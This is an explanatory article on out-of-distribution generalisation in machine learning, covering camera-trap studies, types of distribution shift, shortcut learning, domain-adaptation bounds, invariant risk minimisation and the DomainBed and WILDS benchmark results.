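# Out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning and the gap between reported progress and robustness in deployment

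## What out-of-distribution generalisation is and why researchers want it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to work well on data that differ from its training data. Developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train the model on the larger part and test it on the rest, so the test measures only how well the model handles data like its training data. Once the model is in use, the data come from other places, other equipment and later dates, and accuracy often falls. Many researchers are trying to build models whose accuracy falls less.

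Wildlife cameras give an unusually clear example. A camera trap stays in one spot and takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it, so the background hardly changes between images. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures taken by ten of the cameras on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at those ten cameras and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. Excluding empty frames, the classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of images from the old cameras and 41.04% from the new ones. Unknown animals cannot explain the gap, because all the cameras stood in one region with the same fauna and the overall mix of species was similar at old and new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates by more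 than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but slightly increased the ratio between them. Earlier studies of camera-trap classification had reported no results at unseen locations, so readers could not tell from them whether accuracy fell at new sites.

Newer systems do better, though unevenly. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared four openly available models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best model named the species correctly in 90.1% of images, at sites that had contributed nothing to its training. The other three scored between 53% and 56%, although two of them had trained on the same regional images as the best model. Unlike those two, the best model also used an animal detector and an image encoder that other groups had trained on far larger collections. The remaining model, a global classifier called SpeciesNet, is better than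 its score suggests. When unsure, it gives a broader label such as "bovidae family", which Fergus counted as an error because it would not trigger a ranger's alert. When it did name a species, it was right 93.6% of the time.

### The assumption behind ordinary training

A source of data has a probability distribution P(x, y), where x stands for the input (here a picture) and y for the label (here the species). Training usually means searching for the model f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

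(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, and the procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average loss on the training examples estimates R_P(f), the model's average loss over everything the source could produce. Classical theory bounds the difference between the two, provided that new examples also come from P.

Now send the model to work on data with another distribution, Q. Its expected loss there is

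R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

More training data from P improve the estimate of R_P(f) but give no information about the bracketed term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that good performance on Q is therefore possible only if the training environments are related in some way to the one where the model will be used. Every method for out-of-distribution generalisation assumes some such relation, which may not hold.

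In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data and are gathered in the same way. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs in some stated respect. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model receives later. A domain is a set of data that share a source or condition, such as one camera. A shifted test set is one that researchers build to differ from the training data, and deployment shift is the difference that occurs in actual use.

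### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and researchers name a shift according to which factor changes.

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. A camera at a new site brings new backgrounds and new light, but a picture of a coyote still deserves the label "coyote".
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. The camera stays where it is and coyotes become twice as common, while each coyote looks as it did before.
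- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives the case of lenders, who commonly count a customer as defaulting at three months in arrears. If a bank moves the line to four months, the same customer with the same application form can get a different label.

Covariate shift can make a model less accurate because training fits it only to pictures like those in the training set, yet it still returns an answer for any other picture. A model with the right answer for every possible picture would lose nothing, since the right answers don't change. The assumption that P(y | x) stays the same is also hard to rely on. Checking it requires labels from the new site, which the developer lacks, so Amodei and colleagues (2016) call it untestable in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

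Most real shifts combine more than one kind of shift. In the camera-trap data, each site has its own mix of species as well as its own background, and the species mixes evened out only between the two groups of cameras as a whole.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Backgrounds matter so much because they carry information about the label. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Beery and colleagues show that a commercial image-labelling service recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, while its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

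In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. In their toy example, a small network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. All three also work on test images with the same layout, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been relying on position.

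People would call shape the right rule, but nothing in the training images favours it. Using a convolutional network would have ruled out this shortcut, even though the data did not, because such a network is largely insensitive to where an object appears in the image.

ERM makes such outcomes likely because the model can use any feature that lowers the average loss. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss function for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They also don't expect larger datasets to remove the problem. A million more photographs of cows on pasture would only strengthen the link with grass. Their other examples include a language model that judged arguments partly by whether the word "not" occurred, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the marks of particular hospitals.

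However, a drop in performance on new data doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. The animals at a new camera may be smaller, darker or more blurred, which would make any classifier do worse.

### Why it is worth having

The simplest reason to want out-of-distribution generalisation is that the data a model is used on always differ somewhat from its training data. Even pictures from a single camera change over time. Beery and colleagues assigned alternate days to training and testing because splitting the pictures at a single date added further difficulties, as the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons.

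One reason researchers want models that generalise out of distribution is that retraining for every new site and season requires new labels, which can be slow to obtain. Biologists sort camera-trap pictures by hand, and the time this takes limits how much they can study. Some labels cannot be hurried, since a bank has to wait two years to learn whether a two-year loan was good. Labelling is now less of an obstacle for pictures. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted an open model to British wildlife with about 150 labelled animal crops per species or group, and got roughly the same accuracy on new data as with ten times as many.

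Failures can also be hard to detect. A model returns an answer, often with high confidence, even when the input does not resemble its training data. Amodei and colleagues had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and then used on noisy ones. After release, there are usually few or no labels to check the answers against, so errors may go unnoticed for a long time.

Amodei and colleagues build a safety argument on the same observation. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot that has found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors goes to work in an office, where the chemicals do damage and the robot may try to wash somebody's pet. In another, an autonomous agent overloads a power grid because it has confidently misread how much power a region needs. Good behaviour in the situations that testers thought of is weak evidence about behaviour in others, and a safety check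 that is itself a trained model can also fail without warning. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a system that often performs well on new data and gives some sign when it does not, so that it can act cautiously or call for a person. Their thought experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

Human vision seems to show that out-of-distribution generalisation is possible. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, remark that people develop robust vision despite learning to see in a small and locally biased environment. It is unclear how much this implies for machine learning, because people have years of visual experience, while the camera-trap classifier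 had general pretraining and 13,553 training pictures. People also take shortcuts, as students do when they pass an exam by rote learning.

Researchers usually study out-of-distribution generalisation as domain generalisation, which means training a model on some domains so that it works on one it has not seen. In domain adaptation, the developer also has some data, labelled or not, from the new domain. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate task, in which a camera-trap model, for example, should flag a species outside its label set as unknown. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese wildlife images, tests this separately from naming known species at new sites.

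### An old doubt about progress

Researchers had this concern before deep learning became popular. In 2006 Hand, a statistician with long experience of credit scoring, considered the assumption that training and future data share one distribution and suspected it was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". He argued that elaborate methods add little to simple ones. On ten randomly chosen datasets, a linear method from the 1930s achieved about 85% or more of the best published method's improvement over naive guessing. Elaborate methods gain the rest by fitting fine detail in the data, the part he expected to change soonest.

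He illustrated this with two-year loans from a major British bank. He built a linear classifier and a decision tree on every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to the alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. Loan outcomes take two years to arrive, and roughly the 40,000th customer was applying by the time the bank knew how the first 5,000 loans had turned out, so the tree would have entered service just as its advantage disappeared.

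One bank's loans are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field, and Stine, in *Comment*, wrote that he had expected a richer set of failures. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected that methods can be overhyped and still be important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the advances were substantial and accepted Friedman's example of a zip code classifier, adding that the distributions there are probably fairly static. His doubt therefore applies where the distributions change. His preference for simple models has held up less well than his diagnosis, since the best model in Fergus's African comparison uses a large pretrained network.

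Torralba and Efros raised the same doubt about computer vision. They trained a classifier to tell which of twelve popular image datasets a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Then they trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested each on all six. The mean score (average precision, out of 100) was 53.4 on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5 on the others. The Caltech-101 classifier had the best score on its own dataset but also lost the most, falling from 96.9 to 26.7 on the others. The PASCAL VOC classifier scored only 35.2 on its own dataset but 32.6 on the others. Some of the loss has nothing to do with learning, because the datasets show different kinds of cars from different angles. No reasonable algorithm could learn to recognise a family saloon from the side if its training set contained only racing cars seen from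 behind.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset-guessing game with modern networks on three huge web collections and reached 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that dataset bias had not gone away. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of this success can come from traces of each picture's original resolution, which survive resizing. When they grouped the pictures by content instead, the groups matched the datasets little better than chance. Their content features may miss fine distinctions, so some real difference could remain, but the network meant to expose dataset bias appears to have used a shortcut itself.

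### A gain on a test and a gain in use

Torralba and Efros asked whether datasets measure expected performance on a real-world task. Shifted test sets partly address this question, because a model can't score well on them merely by fitting the biases of its training source. But shifted test sets also come from particular sources and have their own biases.

Researchers therefore need to distinguish a gain on a shifted test set from a gain in use. The first means that one model or method scores higher than another on data chosen because they differ from the training data. The second means that the people who rely on the model get fewer wrong answers, or make better decisions, on the data they actually have. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. The study ran BioCLIP 2, a large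 model for recognising species, on 546 camera traps without further training, giving it a list of the species to expect at each. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. An average over all the cameras would mislead users at both groups. Jeon and colleagues argue that ecologists want reliable accuracy at a particular camera as the seasons change, which a ranking of models across many sites does not provide. A higher score on a shifted test set is evidence of a gain in use to the extent that the shift in the test resembles the shift at the site, and researchers need evidence of that resemblance too.

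## Naming the expected shift and what theory allows

A developer who wants a model to work on new data should first write down what may change in use and what will stay the same. For camera traps, the developer might write that new cameras will stand in the same region and photograph the same species, and that the backgrounds, light and mix of species will differ but each species will look the same. People at the new site can check these assumptions, and they determine which training methods could work.

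No method can work well under every shift. Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time at the site where it was trained. At a site where every label is reversed, it would be right 5% of the time, and any classifier that did well there would fail at the original site. The training data are the same whichever site comes next, so no training procedure can prepare a classifier for both.

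### A bound on the error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a developer can guarantee and under which assumptions. Their bound applies to a yes-or-no classifier h that comes from some class of classifiers H, such as all linear ones. A developer trains h in a source domain S and uses it in a target domain T. Leaving out a term for the finite number of samples, the bound is

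error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error, error_S(h), is the error rate that an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair in H. If two classifiers agree on almost all source inputs but disagree on many target inputs, source data can't show which of them to trust on the target. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the divergence. Torralba and Efros's game of guessing which dataset a picture came from works in much the same way.

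The joint error λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when the two domains need different rules, for example when two banks define default differently.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the smallest total error.

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two rates.
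2. The rate of disagreement in the target is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than in the source.
3. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two source errors combined.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Nobody can check λ without target labels, because two target domains can have identical inputs and opposite labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need a classifier trained on another domain. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same across products. That argument is reasonable, but it is based on knowledge about reviews rather than a measurement of λ.

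The bound is also too loose to predict an error rate. When the source was book or DVD reviews and the target was clothing reviews, the divergence term alone was well over ½, an error rate worse than guessing. Sources further from the target did, however, give higher target error. In domain generalisation the developer lacks even unlabelled target data, so the divergence is unknown too. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a bound for that case, but it still contains a divergence between source and target that training cannot reduce.

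### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a small example in which the shift is known exactly. They took MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in both training and test data. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment (their word for a domain), 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

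ERM pools the two training environments, and in the pooled data colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Shape and colour point to different labels in about a third of the images, and colour is correct in roughly 65% of those. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to use colour and ignore shape. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows follow from how the dataset was constructed, and the others are averages over ten training runs.

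| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The ERM network did far worse than chance in the test. Its training accuracy was above 85%, probably because it also memorised some of the flipped labels.

An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, which here means shape. Its accuracy is ten points lower than the colour rule's in the training environments and 65 points higher in the test environment. It does better only where colour is right less than 75% of the time, so it would do worse at a new site where colour is still right 80% or 90% of the time. Whether a developer should want the invariant predictor therefore depends on the shift they expect.

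The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is the difference between 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. A developer who pools and shuffles the two environments loses that sign. Such shuffling is common, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST also mixed writers to make the training and test sets alike.

### What each method assumes

**Reweighting** gives more influence to training examples that resemble the target data. The developer multiplies each example's loss by Q(x)/P(x), the probability of that input in the target data divided by its probability in the training data, so that the weighted average training loss estimates the average loss on the target data. This requires P(y | x) to stay the same and the training data to include every kind of input found in the target data, because weights can't replace missing examples. Colored MNIST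 violates the first requirement because the label probabilities for a digit of a given shape and colour differ between training and test. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on pretraining, Zhai (2025) concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected under distribution shift.

**Worst-group training** replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which looks for the model f that minimises

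max over groups g of R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the average loss in group g. It assumes that the new data will be some mixture of the groups the developer has named. Arjovsky and colleagues show that training on the worst environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, so it protects against new proportions of familiar conditions but not against new conditions.

Which rule worst-group training favours depends on how the groups are chosen. If the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training environments, the colour rule is right 80% of the time even in the worse one, so worst-group training still favours colour. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule is always wrong in two of them, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in all four. Worst-group training then favours shape, but the developer must already suspect colour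 to define the groups this way.

**Feature alignment** penalises differences between domains in the distribution of a network's internal features. Correlation alignment (CORAL), for example, compares the features' covariances. Making the features look alike in every domain is meant to help a classifier trained on them work in every domain. Alignment reduces the divergence term in the bound, but it can increase λ if it removes information that the label depends on. It also assumes that the useful features have the same distribution in every domain. Camera-trap data violate this assumption, because each site has its own mix of species, so features that identify species should be distributed differently at each site.

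Alignment can also fail to remove a bad feature. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red in every environment, so a feature that encodes only colour is already aligned. Aligning features separately within each label would expose the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their own method does, but add that it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

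**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** is that method. It looks for a representation Φ, meaning a set of features computed from the input, and a classifier w on top of it, such that the same w is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Rₑ(·∘Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to solve directly, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues train a single model f with a penalty:

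Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + γ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

w is a number that scales the model's output. The slope is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. For a model that relies on colour, the right log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in one environment and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in the other. No single level of confidence is right for both, so the penalty stays above zero. For a model that relies on shape, the right log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 in both, so the penalty is zero.

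IRM assumes that some features have a fixed relation to the label, and that the training environments differ enough to reveal which features don't. It also needs careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), which introduced a later method of the same kind, the Colored MNIST result used a penalty weight γ of about 91,000 after a warm-up of 190 steps, both chosen by a random search over 50 trials.

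**Data augmentation** suits shifts that the developer can name in advance. The developer adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels, on the assumption that the alteration resembles the expected shift and doesn't affect the right answer. Random recolouring would suit Colored MNIST, but not a classifier of ripe and unripe fruit. Arjovsky and colleagues describe augmentation as a way to enforce known invariances and IRM as a way to discover unknown ones. On Colored MNIST, removing the colour, which uses the same knowledge as recolouring, gave 73.0% test accuracy, against 66.9% for IRM.

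In **broad pretraining**, the developer trains a network on a large and varied collection of data, then fits a predictor for the task on top of the network's features. This approach assumes that the network has learned features whose link with the label also holds at the new site. Zhai's theory makes part of this assumption precise. If a network fully captures the association between an input and a second variable, such as an image and its caption, its features are optimal for the tasks compatible with that association. The theorem holds for a fixed data distribution, so it guarantees nothing under a shift. Testers also have to check separately whether the collection already contained data like those at the new site, because if it did, the site is not really unfamiliar to the model.

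### When invariance training fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM needs many training environments, even with unlimited data from each. The paper uses a simplified model in which each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d unstable ones, whose average for each label varies between environments. When the input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more than d training environments.

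If there are d unstable features and at most d environments, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some weighted combination of those features has the same relation to the label in every environment. Each environment adds one linear equation for the d weights, so there are never more equations than unknowns and a solution exists. The combination satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the loss, so the optimal solution includes it, even though its relation to the label generally doesn't hold at a new site.

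Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two environments, which is enough environments under the simplified model, although its digits do not fit that model exactly. Photographs can differ in many ways, but domain generalisation benchmarks often have only three or four training domains.

When the input is a non-linear function of the features, extra environments help only if they come close to covering the conditions the model will meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs close to the training environments and all features for everything else. It matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, and its IRM penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable correlations reverse there. The argument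 proves that such a predictor exists and scores well under IRM's objective, but not that training a real network will produce it. The same argument applies to several later variants of IRM.

Experiments suggest that the worry also applies in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is the reliable feature and shape the unreliable one, and IRM's practical penalty failed more clearly there than in the original arrangement. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of the original IRM code on another coloured MNIST, in which each label came with two colours. IRM did not beat ERM with either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, while a model that saw only grey images worked perfectly.

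### Why ERM fails even on easy tasks

Colored MNIST may also give the wrong idea of why ERM fails. A quarter of its labels are flipped at random, so shape cannot fully predict the label and colour adds real information. A cow's shape, however, is enough to identify it as a cow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, therefore studied tasks in which the reliable feature predicts the label perfectly, and found that models trained with ERM still relied partly on the unreliable feature. They traced this to two causes.

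One is geometric. Consider linear classifiers that separate all the training examples by a fixed margin, and suppose training favours the one with the smallest weights. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights grow with the number of examples to separate. Now suppose most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses shape alone needs weights large enough to separate every example. A classifier that uses the background for the typical pictures needs shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass, so its weights are smaller overall. Training therefore favours the mixture, although shape alone would classify every training picture correctly.

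The other cause is statistical and comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps increase the weight of every feature that correlates with the label, including the background. As the fit improves, the steps shrink. In the linear case, the influence of the background relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so in practice training stops long before that influence disappears. To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers duplicated the typical images in a balanced set until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the unreliable feature.

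In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used pictures of cats and dogs. Most of the training images had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, but tint was not correlated with the label. Accuracy still dropped by about 20 points or more when all the test pictures were greenish. They attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. A developer who checked whether tint predicted the label would have found nothing wrong. They conclude that classifiers fail in several different ways even on the simplest tasks, and they leave open whether one remedy could address all of these failures.

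### Causal features on real data

According to the theory behind IRM, a predictor that uses only the label's direct causes keeps working under any shift that leaves the process producing the label unchanged, even if the other features change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this idea on tabular data about people. For 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains, they identified the features that influence the outcome and compared models trained on those features with models trained on all the features.

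Models trained on all the features were more accurate than those trained only on causal features in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. Using only causal features did not make the drop in accuracy between domains smaller either. Causal methods designed for domain generalisation did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. These findings held up when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causal. They advise practitioners to train the best model they can on everything available.

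*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that in these data the relation between several of the causal features and the outcome changed between domains, while some non-causal features were stable. The assumptions of the causal theory therefore did not hold, and it is unsurprising that models with more stable features to draw on did better. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a practitioner much. Knowing that a feature is a cause was supposed to show that it would be stable, but in these datasets several causal features were not.

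Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The available training domains usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict the label only weakly at the target site. They then ask whether incomplete causal knowledge becomes useful once the developer has a few labelled cases from the target. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new population from its causes and symptoms. The developer knows that one symptom will look different there but is unsure about another. The labelled cases can help the developer choose between a model that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom.

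For linear regression, they prove that this works if there is enough source data, the shift in the inputs is limited, and the candidates' errors in the target differ by more than about log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n the number of labelled target cases. Under favourable conditions, the number of target cases needed then depends only on the number of features, not on how much accuracy the developer demands. If the difference is smaller, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. Large shifts in the causal mechanisms produce large differences between candidates, so partial causal knowledge helps most when the developer expects a big change and can say which features it may affect.

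## Choosing baselines and selecting the model fairly

Theory can suggest which shifts a method might handle, but only a test can show whether it does. Researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, normally ERM, on domains that neither model was trained on. The new method can score higher in this comparison even when it is no better than ERM.

Researchers can make a new method look better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by treating the two differently. Every training method has hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, that the developer fixes before training. A researcher who tries fifty settings for the new method and one for ERM is partly measuring the value of tuning. Giving one method a larger network or stronger data augmentation has a similar effect. Researchers can also create a gain by using accuracy on the target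 domain to choose the settings or decide when to stop training. That requires labels that a developer facing a new domain does not have.

Luck alone can make one method look better than the others. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers' measurements are typically off by about one point (the standard error). If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all ten measurements fall below 70 + z is Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance for a single one. The highest measurement will then average about 71.5%, with roughly a one in five chance of being 72% or more. With twenty methods, the winner's expected lead over its true accuracy grows to almost 1.9 points. If the researchers measure the winner again on fresh runs, its expected score is 70%.

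### The DomainBed protocol

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. Some researchers did not say how they had chosen hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out the use of test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and ran ERM and eight specialised methods on it under the same conditions.

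DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each with several domains. PACS, for instance, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The protocol trains a model on all domains but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. Each method gets 20 randomly drawn hyperparameter settings per test domain. Except on two small digit datasets, all methods start from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and use the same data augmentation. To see how much the results depended on luck in the hyperparameter search, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

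They chose among the 20 candidates in three ways:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds back each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains held back. A final model with those settings then trains on all the training domains. This rule treats old and new domains as draws from one larger population of domains.
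- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model with the best accuracy on held-back examples from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark. They report it to show how much better selection could help, and allow each method only 20 looks at the target.

The table shows average accuracy (%) over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the methods compared with it. MMD is a feature-alignment method like CORAL.

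| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

None of the eight rivals beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. On four of the datasets, ERM also beat the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in the literature, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. They suspect that the larger network, the augmentation and the careful tuning explain this, and add that some of the rival methods might improve on ERM if the same changes were made in their original set-ups.

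The selection rule changed the results more than the choice between ERM and its best rival did. Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 1.9 points. A researcher who tuned a new method on the target domain and compared it with ERM's score under training-domain validation would see a gain of about two points even if the new method were identical to ERM. On Terra Incognita, which uses four of Beery and colleagues' cameras, the same change raised ERM from 47.2% to 52.7%, a larger gain than the best rival's 2.1-point lead over ERM under training-domain validation.

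Colored MNIST shows the effect most clearly. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over the three environments. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can find the reliable feature in this dataset, but a developer who selects by accuracy on the training domains has no reason to choose the settings that do so. IRM's overall lead over ERM under oracle selection also comes from this one dataset, since IRM was 1.8 points behind on average on the other six.

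### Real shifts in WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of these datasets resemble real problems, because somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues therefore worked with specialists in each field to assemble *WILDS* (2020), ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Some tests use new domains, some use familiar domains and measure performance on the group where the model does worst, and some combine the two.

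The table gives their results. Higher is always better, and most scores are percentages. The measure differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The "ERM, ID" column is an in-distribution comparison, and the other columns are scores on the shifted test set.

| Dataset and task | Shift | ERM, ID | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: species in camera-trap photos | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
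| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: genetic changes in cell images | new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of molecules | new core structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photos | new places and times | 63.3 | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
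| FMoW: land use from satellites | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellites | new countries, worse of town and country | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon: ratings from reviews | new users, tenth percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150: code completion | new code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

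As with the camera traps, some of a drop may come from harder test data, such as images of dense wheat fields. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked this by training another model partly on data from the test domains. For wheat, that model scored 63.3 and the ordinary one scored 49.6 on the same images, so the difficulty of the new fields does not explain the whole drop. (The 51.2 in the table comes from a slightly different test set.) The gaps do not show how often a shift hurts performance, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused a large drop. They left out several candidates, including a driving dataset on which changes of weather, time and place made little difference.

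GroupDRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments is the one large success. The test measures accuracy on the worst group among those present in training, which GroupDRO was designed to improve. CORAL and IRM gained about ten points on the same dataset, but Koh and colleagues trace this to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority group. A reader who saw only the scores would credit the gains to feature alignment and invariance. On the other nine datasets, no method clearly beat ERM. CORAL led ERM by 1.8 points on iWildCam, where ERM's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 between runs.

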